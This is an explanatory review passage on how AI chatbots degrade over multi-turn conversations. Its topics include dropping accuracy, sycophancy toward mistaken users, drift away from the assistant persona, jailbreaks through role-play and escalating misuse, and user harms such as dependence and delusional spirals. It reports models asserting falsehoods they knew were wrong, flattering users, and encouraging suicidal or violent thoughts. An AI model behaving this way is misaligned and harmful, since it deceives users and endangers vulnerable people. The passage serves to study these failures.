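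Laban and colleagues separated ability from unreliability by comparing the ten runs of each instruction. If $P_{90}$ and $P_{10}$ are the 90th and 10th percentiles of a model's scores on an instruction, then

$$\text{aptitude} = P_{90}, \qquad \text{unreliability} = P_{90}-P_{10}.$$

In conversation, the models' aptitude fell by 16% and their unreliability rose by 112%. They could often still do the task, but their scores on good and bad runs of the same instruction differed by about 50 points out of 100. Making the replies less random hardly helped in conversation. At the least random setting, GPT-4o's unreliability fell from 17.8 points to 2.8 on complete instructions, but stayed at about 30 in conversation.

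The researchers noticed that models often answered too early, filled the gaps with assumptions and then relied on their own wrong answers. A further test on four of the tasks supports this explanation:

| How GPT-4o received the task | Average score (%) |
| --- | --- |
| Complete instruction in one message | 93.0 |
| All the pieces listed in one message | 90.9 |
| One piece per turn | 59.1 |
| One piece per turn, then all of them repeated in a final message | 76.6 |

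In the last row, the final message gave GPT-4o all the information it needed. The model still scored 14 points lower than when it received the same list with no history, so something in the earlier conversation was lowering its score.

Models don't do worse on every task when information arrives over several turns. They translated a document just as well when they received it two sentences at a time, since each new sentence left the earlier translation correct. Health advice is less like translation, because a new fact about the user's medicines can change the whole answer.

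Newer models do somewhat better. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, September 2026) repeated the comparison with five models. GPT-5.6 Luna lost 13.7 points out of 100 and Grok 4.5 lost 16.4, while the older GPT-4o lost 19.3. Grok 4.5 scored highest on complete instructions but did not have the smallest loss, so the single-turn score again did not identify the steadiest model.

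Training can also recover much of the lost accuracy. *Found in Conversation* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on tasks given piece by piece rose from 44.7% to 71.7% after training that included examples of waiting to answer until the user had given enough information.

### Changing what the model said earlier

Li and colleagues also tested whether models' own replies cause the loss. They took finished conversations, replaced every earlier reply with "Acknowledged", kept the user's messages and had the model write its last reply again. Scores rose by an average of 2.7 points, about a seventh of the average loss.

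The average change was small, but it varied widely between tasks. Removing the model's earlier replies raised scores by 22.3 points on tasks where it had to choose commands for other software. It lowered them by 13.3 points on programming tasks, probably because the earlier replies had contained useful code. DeepSeek V3.2 did worse overall without its earlier replies.

A model may also improve simply because it gets another try. To account for this, the researchers had Qwen3-14B rewrite its last reply in 40 conversations, with its earlier replies either intact or replaced. The rewritten replies scored 35.8 points higher when the earlier ones were replaced. This shows that a model's earlier replies can make its later ones worse, but the researchers had chosen conversations that had gone badly, so the usual benefit of replacing replies would be much smaller.

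A model's earlier replies can also affect whether it refuses a request. *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction* reports an experiment that varied the history of conversations designed to obtain harmful answers, while keeping the final message the same. Inserting a refusal into the history made the model less likely to comply later. Continuing an earlier pattern can therefore make a model safer as well as less safe.

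### Giving way to a mistaken user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, even when it is wrong. According to *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (2026), Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that when users insisted on false medical information, models went along with it at rates of up to 100%.

Several other tests from 2025 used short conversations or prepared scripts. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had a simulated user argue for up to 25 turns, responding to each of the model's replies. The user was sincere but mistaken, and never conceded. Half of the 200 conversations per model began with a question that assumed something false, and half with a request for advice that assumed a stereotype. The researchers counted a failure only when the model asserted the user's false belief or stereotype as a general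 truth.

| Model | False belief, by turn 5 (%) | False belief, by turn 25 (%) | Stereotype, by turn 5 (%) | Stereotype, by turn 25 (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51 | 97 | 41 | 62 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50 | 92 | 30 | 55 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42 | 74 | 9 | 21 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25 | 65 | 0 | 20 |

(The false-belief figures include the 2% to 8% of cases where the model never gave the right answer. Claude Sonnet 5 was also the judge, which may have affected its own score.)

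A five-turn test misses many failures, but most of these results don't show that models become more likely to fail with each turn. If GPT-5.6 Terra had continued to give way to false beliefs at its early rate, it would have failed in 76% of conversations by turn 25, but it actually failed in 65%. On stereotypes, however, it had no failures in the first five turns and ten in the next five, which would be very unlikely at a constant rate.

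Models often gave in to users even though their reasoning still contained the right answer. In one conversation, DeepSeek V4 Pro correctly explained that traffic lights detect cars by sensing metal. At turn 12, it agreed with the user that the lights weigh cars, although it had described agreeing as a lie in its reasoning. Among the models whose reasoning the researchers could read, the reasoning still contained the correct position in 50% to 89% of the failures they examined.

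Emotional appeals seemed to weaken the model's position most often. It weakened on 44.3% of turns with an emotional appeal, compared with 21.6% of turns with plain disagreement. But the simulated user chose its own tactics, so it may have used emotional appeals when the model's position was already weakening.

This kind of failure doesn't always require a conversation. *Not One Belief* (2026) separately varied whether a user disagreed and whether they stated a wrong answer. For short factual questions, the stated wrong answer accounted for almost all of the effect. A single prompt can include a wrong answer, so single-turn tests should be able to detect much of this problem.

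The evidence is mixed on whether models give in more often when users repeat a wrong opinion. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) reports that all three models tested changed more correct answers after several rounds of wrong opinions than after one. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), which tested models that process images, found little difference between one turn and several when users stated a mistaken belief. On maths problems with pictures, the models' reasoning gave way less often over several turns (27.6%) than in one (39.6%).

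Testers also need to distinguish sympathy from agreement. *FIGS* (2026) points out that some of the best-known earlier studies did not separate acknowledging a user's concern from endorsing an unsupported claim. A chatbot can tell the warfarin user that back pain sounds miserable without agreeing that one ibuprofen can't hurt.

### Drift from the assistant's usual character

Developers train a model to act as a helpful assistant, but it can also play other characters. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked inside three open models for signs that they were leaving the assistant role. A model represents text internally as long lists of numbers. The researchers recorded these numbers while each model played up to 275 roles, such as a consultant or a ghost, and while it behaved normally. The difference between the two averages is a direction $v$. If $h$ is the list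 of numbers behind a reply, the product $\langle h,v\rangle$ measures how close the model is to its usual character.

Other models then played users in conversations of up to 15 turns with the models being tested. The tested models drifted only slightly during coding and writing help, but much further in conversations that resembled therapy and in philosophical discussions about AI, although nobody was trying to manipulate them.

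The user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell along this direction, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it moved from the previous reply. The models seem to have reacted mainly to what the user had just written rather than drifting steadily away from the assistant role. A single-turn test could therefore detect some of this drift if it included the right messages. Those messages are hard to choose, because people rarely start a conversation with what they would say at turn ten.

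Drift isn't harmful in itself, but it can make harm more likely. When Lu and colleagues had a model play a role in the first turn and asked a harmful question in the second, models further from their usual character tended to give more harmful answers (the correlations were 0.39 to 0.52). The researchers also tried preventing the drift by adjusting the numbers during a reply:

$$h \leftarrow h - v\cdot\min(\langle h,v\rangle-\tau,\,0)$$

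The intervention has no effect while the model stays above a chosen limit $\tau$, and pulls it back if it falls below. With it, two of the models gave nearly 60% fewer harmful answers to prompts that used role-play to get around their training, with no overall loss on four tests of ability. This is good evidence that the internal change contributes to harmful behaviour and doesn't merely accompany it.

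*State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction* reports a related change in a small model, Llama 3 8B, during deliberate attempts at misuse. An internal signal associated with refusal measured 2.35 for the original harmful request. It fell to 0.13 after the first turn of a conversation, 0.08 after the second and about −0.01 after the third. Nearly all the decline came by the end of the first turn, which also reworded the request, so these figures are weak evidence for a gradual effect of conversation.

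### Whether early instructions fade

A developer or user may also set a model's character or rules at the start of a conversation. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which copies of Llama 2 70B talked to each other and drifted significantly from their set character within eight rounds. The copies may have drifted because their instructions lost influence over time, or because of the growing amount of text they had written themselves.

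A message's influence seems to depend on more than how recent it is. Laban and colleagues found that models relied too heavily on the first and last turns and neglected those in the middle. A user who mentions warfarin at turn three of eight may therefore be worse off than one who mentions it at the start.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives more direct evidence that models can retain instructions less well on long runs. OpenAI saw this in its own models and found that training them to retain instructions helped. The company had paused internal use of one long-running model after it failed in ways that existing tests had not captured.

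## Harm to users that builds up through conversation

Scoring a chatbot's replies doesn't measure what happens to the person who reads them. The warfarin user might see a clear warning about ibuprofen and take some anyway, or get a poor answer and ask a pharmacist instead. DistressBench can measure how well a model answers a person in crisis, but not whether that person then calls anyone.

Randomized trials can show that a chatbot caused a change in its users, but they are short and few of their participants are at serious risk. Conversation logs include some from people who came to serious harm, but they seldom show what caused it. Lawsuits and company statements describe events that researchers can't observe, and outsiders can rarely check these accounts.

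### Good answers and poor decisions

In 2025, Andrew Bean and colleagues reported a randomized trial in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*. They gave 1,298 people in Britain short medical scenarios from a set of ten. Participants had to name a condition that could explain the symptoms and decide what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and the rest used whatever source they would normally use.

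When given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in less than 44.2%. They did no better than the people who used their usual sources.

Participants and models both contributed to the failure. Participants often left out details that mattered, much as Taylor's library users did. Models also suggested relevant conditions that participants then left out of their final answers, so a judge scoring the models' replies would have recorded a success even though the participant's answer was wrong. Neither exam-style medical benchmarks nor simulated patients predicted how badly participants would do.

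The participants were acting out scenarios, and someone with real chest pain might read the answer more carefully. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. But the gap between 94.9% and 34.5% is large enough that a developer could greatly improve a model's medical knowledge and barely help the people using it.

### A month of daily conversations

Participants in the medical trial needed the chatbot only briefly. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) studied the effects of repeated use in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They had 2,028 British adults talk to a version of Llama 3.1 70B for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

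The researchers made five versions of the model by adjusting the numbers inside it, a method similar to the one Lu and colleagues used to keep models in the assistant role. The versions ranged from one that was cold and formal to one that acted as if it wanted a relationship with the user, joking, claiming experiences of its own and showing interest in the person's life. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to a version of the model and to either personal and emotional topics or British politics.

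In the first session, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions about 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because ratings of the relationship-seeking versions fell by 0.17 points per session while ratings of the colder ones rose by 0.19.

Attachment, by contrast, increased. Each week, participants reported how sad they felt when the conversations ended. Averaged over the month, people using relationship-seeking versions of the model scored 6 points higher on this measure. Their scores also rose faster, though most of the rise came in the last week, when everyone was about to lose access. Meanwhile, participants felt less and less understood by the model.

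Kirk and colleagues describe this as "wanting" separating from "liking". They classed 23% of participants as wanting the chatbot more over the month while liking it less. To express how much the warm versions contributed, they used the number needed to harm, a measure from epidemiology. If $p_1$ is the share of people with a bad outcome in the exposed group and $p_0$ the share in the comparison group, then

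$$\text{NNH} = \frac{1}{p_1-p_0}$$

The result was 23, meaning that about four more people in every hundred fell into this group with the relationship-seeking versions than with the colder ones. For people who had a relationship-seeking version and also discussed emotional topics, the result was 11, or about nine more in every hundred. The pattern resembles an early sign of dependence, but it is not a diagnosis, and most participants did not have it.

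A separate group of 1,506 people had just one conversation and answered questions a month later. In that group, whether the model was warm or cold made no detectable difference to how much people wanted AI companionship. Among people who talked with a model for a month, the warm versions raised that desire by nearly 6 points, an effect that a single-session study would have missed. The researchers did not randomly assign people to the two groups, so comparing one group with the other is less reliable than making comparisons within each.

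Despite this attachment, the warm versions had made no measurable difference to depression, anxiety, loneliness or general wellbeing after four weeks, though they briefly improved people's mood after each conversation. People who had discussed emotional topics ended the month with very slightly worse emotional health than those who had discussed politics (a difference of 0.06 standard deviations). Results from the single-conversation group suggest that the emotional conversations failed to help rather than caused harm, since people who discussed politics seem to have improved while those who discussed emotional topics stayed about the same.

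Kirk and colleagues point out that developers usually train chatbots on user preferences collected from single interactions, when a warm model has its greatest advantage. A developer who followed those ratings would choose the versions that people grew both tired of and attached to.

### Time spent with ChatGPT

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran a similar trial with ChatGPT, reported in full in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). Participants used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to use text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their own choice.

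People who spent more time with ChatGPT each day were lonelier at the end of the month, socialized less with other people, and scored higher for emotional dependence and problematic use. The analysis accounted for their scores at the start. But the study did not assign people to different amounts of use, so something else could have caused both the heavier use and the worse outcomes. For example, a breakup in week two might have made someone lonelier and also led them to talk to ChatGPT more.

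Random assignment did affect how long people talked. Those with the engaging voice averaged 6.16 minutes a day, compared with 4.35 for those with text. At equal amounts of use, the voice users were less lonely and less dependent than the text users. But that comparison leaves out the extra time the voice encouraged. If the extra time does harm, an engaging voice could look better in this analysis than it is in practice.

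On average, participants became slightly less lonely over the month and also socialized less. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so holidays or the season could explain both changes, as Fang and colleagues note. Only 981 of the 2,539 people recruited finished, and the heaviest user averaged less than 28 minutes a day. We can't learn much from the trial about someone who talks to a chatbot for hours every night.

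The best large source on heavier users is *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), the companion study of ChatGPT's logs. Automated classifiers searched more than three million conversations for signs such as loneliness, affection or dependence, without any researcher reading them. The study also followed about 6,000 of the heaviest users of ChatGPT's voice mode for up to three months.

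Even among these heavy users, most of the emotional signs appeared in fewer than 1% of a typical user's conversations. They were common only in the top tenth of users, and for a few they appeared in more than half of conversations. An average over all users would hide this small group almost completely.

The number of emotional signs stayed the same or fell over time for most heavy users, but it rose for a small minority. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether the chatbot had caused the increase or something had happened in those people's lives, such as the death of a spouse, because the logs cover only their use of ChatGPT.

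### Failures that users don't mention

Companies also learn about problems from complaints, corrections and signs of frustration. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, measured how many problems these signals miss. They took 100,000 English conversations from WildChat, leaving out immediate refusals and conversations that the dataset's creators had marked as adversarial or explicit. They then had Claude Opus 4.6 judge whether each conversation had gone wrong and whether the user had reacted.

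The model found a failure in 63% of the conversations. In 79% of those, the user gave no sign of a problem. In another 12% the user reacted, and the remaining 9% contained both failures the user reacted to and failures the user didn't. In one common type, which Potts and Sudhof call the "confidence trap", the chatbot states something false with certainty and the user accepts it. The warfarin user who thanks the chatbot and goes out to buy ibuprofen would be an example.

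However, 63% of the sampled conversations had only one turn, and a user who never sends a second message can hardly complain about the first answer. In multi-turn conversations, 50% of failures were invisible, so most of the invisible failures must have come from single-turn conversations for the overall share to reach 79%. Single-turn tests could in principle detect many of these, since the mistake is already in the one reply.

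Failed conversations are also hard to distinguish from ones the user left satisfied. The most common type of failure in the study is the "walkaway", in which the conversation stops before the user's problem seems solved, but some of those users may have had all they needed. Two AI models agreed on 94% of the failure labels when both worked from the same summary of signals that AI models had already extracted, and on 86% when they read the conversations themselves. Even where the models agreed, both could have been wrong about what the user wanted.

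To see whether newer models have the same problem, Potts and Sudhof had four of them answer 2,000 of the single-turn prompts. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to below 10%, which is encouraging. Most of the remaining failures were still invisible, but we can learn little from that because the original users never saw the new answers and so couldn't object to them.

### When a chatbot supports a delusion

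The most serious cases involve people who lost touch with reality during long exchanges with a chatbot. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) obtained the logs of 19 such people, some through a support group, for *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Half the conversations had 14 messages or fewer, but the average was 82, so a minority were extremely long.

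About half of the participants developed scientific theories on subjects such as faster-than-light travel, and about half discussed whether AI is sentient. One began by using the chatbot to write fiction and came to believe that it was a sentient version of one of the characters. A judge who read only an early story request would have had no reason to object. One participant died by suicide.

A model labelled every message. In a sample that the researchers checked, its labels matched the majority human label 78% of the time. In more than a third of its messages, the chatbot attributed great importance to the user or the user's ideas. It told one user that their idea was the kind that becomes a multibillion-dollar business.

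The researchers manually checked every message labelled as expressing suicidal or violent thoughts. They confirmed 69 of the 81 labelled as suicidal and 82 of the 133 labelled as violent, then looked at how the chatbot had responded.

| Chatbot's response | After suicidal thoughts (%) | After violent thoughts (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Acknowledged the person's feelings | 66.2 | 59.6 |
| Discouraged harm or, for suicidal thoughts, referred to outside help | 56.4 | 16.7 |
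| Encouraged or facilitated harm | 9.9 | 33.3 |

(Responses can fall into more than one row. The paper also gives 17% as the rate of encouraging or facilitating violence, so the 33.3% is uncertain.)

Romantic messages were also more common in long conversations. After a message expressing romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. But the analysis compared messages at the same relative position, such as halfway through, and a message halfway through a long conversation has more messages after it than one halfway through a short conversation. The result therefore doesn't show whether romance prolonged the conversations or longer conversations led to romance.

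Moore and colleagues say their sample is not representative. They included only people who reported harm and whose logs showed signs of delusion, and they had no comparison group of ordinary heavy users, so their study can't show how often chatbots contribute to delusions or whether these chatbots flattered their users more than others do. It does show what the conversations contained, which earlier research had mostly pieced together from news reports and doctors' notes.

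A formal model offers one explanation of how flattery could have this effect. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) studies users who update their beliefs rationally in response to a chatbot that tends to agree with them. A simpler calculation gives the basic idea. Suppose someone gives a strange idea a 1% chance of being true, and assumes that a chatbot is 1.5 times as likely to agree with a true idea as with a false one. After $k$ agreeing replies, the odds they give the idea are

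$$\frac{0.01}{0.99}\times 1.5^{k}$$

One agreeing reply from a chatbot might raise a user's confidence in an idea from 1% to 1.5%, which no judge would worry about. If the user treats each further agreement as equally strong new evidence, their confidence reaches 37% after ten replies and 97% after twenty. But if the chatbot would have agreed whether or not the idea was true, none of the twenty replies was evidence for it.

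In the paper's model, restricting the chatbot to true statements reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. Accuracy alone may not be enough because a chatbot can mislead people by selecting the true facts that suit them. A test that checks each reply for false statements would pass all of these replies. The model shows that this process is possible, but not that it explains what happened to any real person.

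### What OpenAI has said about long conversations

In *Helping people when they need it most* (26 August 2025), OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards work best in short exchanges and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". For example, ChatGPT might correctly give a crisis line when someone first mentions suicide, but after many more messages give an answer that breaks its rules. OpenAI also described a user who has not slept for two nights and says they feel invincible. ChatGPT could subtly reinforce that belief by responding with curiosity.

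The company's admission is important evidence because the company had little to gain from making it and can see conversations that outside researchers can't. But it did not publish how often the safeguards failed or after how many messages, so outside researchers could not check whether the problem was common.

OpenAI made the statement as Maria and Matt Raine sued the company over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam, by suicide. They allege that ChatGPT assisted in his suicide, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Admits Safety Controls ‘Degrade,’ As Wrongful Death Lawsuit Grabs Headlines*. OpenAI denied responsibility in its reply to the court in November 2025. The company's general admission about long conversations doesn't establish that weakened safeguards caused Adam's death, which would require evidence about his own conversations and circumstances.

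Moore and colleagues mention seven later lawsuits, filed against OpenAI in November 2025, alleging dependency, delusions and suicide. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes eight more by state attorneys general and five by private plaintiffs in one week of October 2026. The claims in these suits vary, and many of the states' claims resemble earlier ones against Meta over social media, so the number of lawsuits is a poor measure of how often long conversations do harm.

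OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported that an update had led to 65% to 80% fewer replies that fell short of the company's standards. According to The Decoder, OpenAI put reliability at over 95% in longer, more challenging conversations.

Tests that OpenAI published in May 2026 suggest that the problem was not solved. They measured how often ChatGPT gave the intended safe response in artificial high-risk conversations, before and after another update. In long conversations about suicide or self-harm, the rate rose by 50%. Since it cannot exceed 100%, the earlier model had responded safely in at most two thirds of those tests. OpenAI had designed the tests to be difficult, which may explain most of the difference between this result and the 95% figure.

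OpenAI also tested cases where the warning signs came in one conversation and the related request in another. With GPT-5.5 Instant, then the default model, safe responses improved by 52% for harm to others and 39% for suicide and self-harm. The "safety summaries" that carry information between conversations scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy. A mistake in a summary could affect how ChatGPT responds to someone in a later, unrelated conversation.

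All of these scores measure replies. They are good evidence that ChatGPT now follows OpenAI's rules more often in such tests, but OpenAI did not report whether people in distress were more likely to get help or less likely to come to harm.

### Rare cases, existing illness and real benefits

Severe cases are rare as a share of users. The Star (2025) reported OpenAI's estimates that about 0.07% of weekly users have conversations with signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal intent. ChatGPT had over 400 million weekly users in early 2025, so those shares would come to about 280,000 and 600,000 people a week. The support group that helped Moore and colleagues had documented almost 300 cases of delusions linked to chatbots, but the true number could be far higher because the group counted only people who came forward.

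OpenAI's estimates don't measure harm caused by ChatGPT. Many people have suicidal thoughts or psychotic symptoms before they ever use a chatbot, and some will mention them when they do. City AM's *ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI acknowledges people who are already struggling may simply be turning to its model. In the trial by Fang and colleagues, people's loneliness at the start also strongly predicted their loneliness at the end.

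Random assignment deals with this objection for the milder effects. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, the participants who became more attached to a warm chatbot had not chosen it, so their earlier loneliness can't explain the difference. Researchers can't ethically run such a trial to test whether a chatbot drives people to delusions or suicide. They would need to follow large numbers of users over time, with information about their health before they started using chatbots. Companies could start by sharing anonymized records of harmful and borderline cases with independent researchers, as Moore and colleagues ask.

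A user's existing illness also doesn't make it acceptable for a chatbot to worsen it. If someone is already becoming delusional, a chatbot that agrees with them may do more damage than it would to other people. A safety test that represents only the average user would miss this, however many turns it had.

Long conversations can also help people. Moore and colleagues describe a randomized trial of a therapy chatbot for American adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders, in which symptoms fell significantly compared with those of people on a waiting list. Its developers built the chatbot for treatment, so the result may not apply to ChatGPT. But talking about suicidal thoughts can help, and a general-purpose chatbot that ended every long or painful conversation could leave some people with nobody to talk to.
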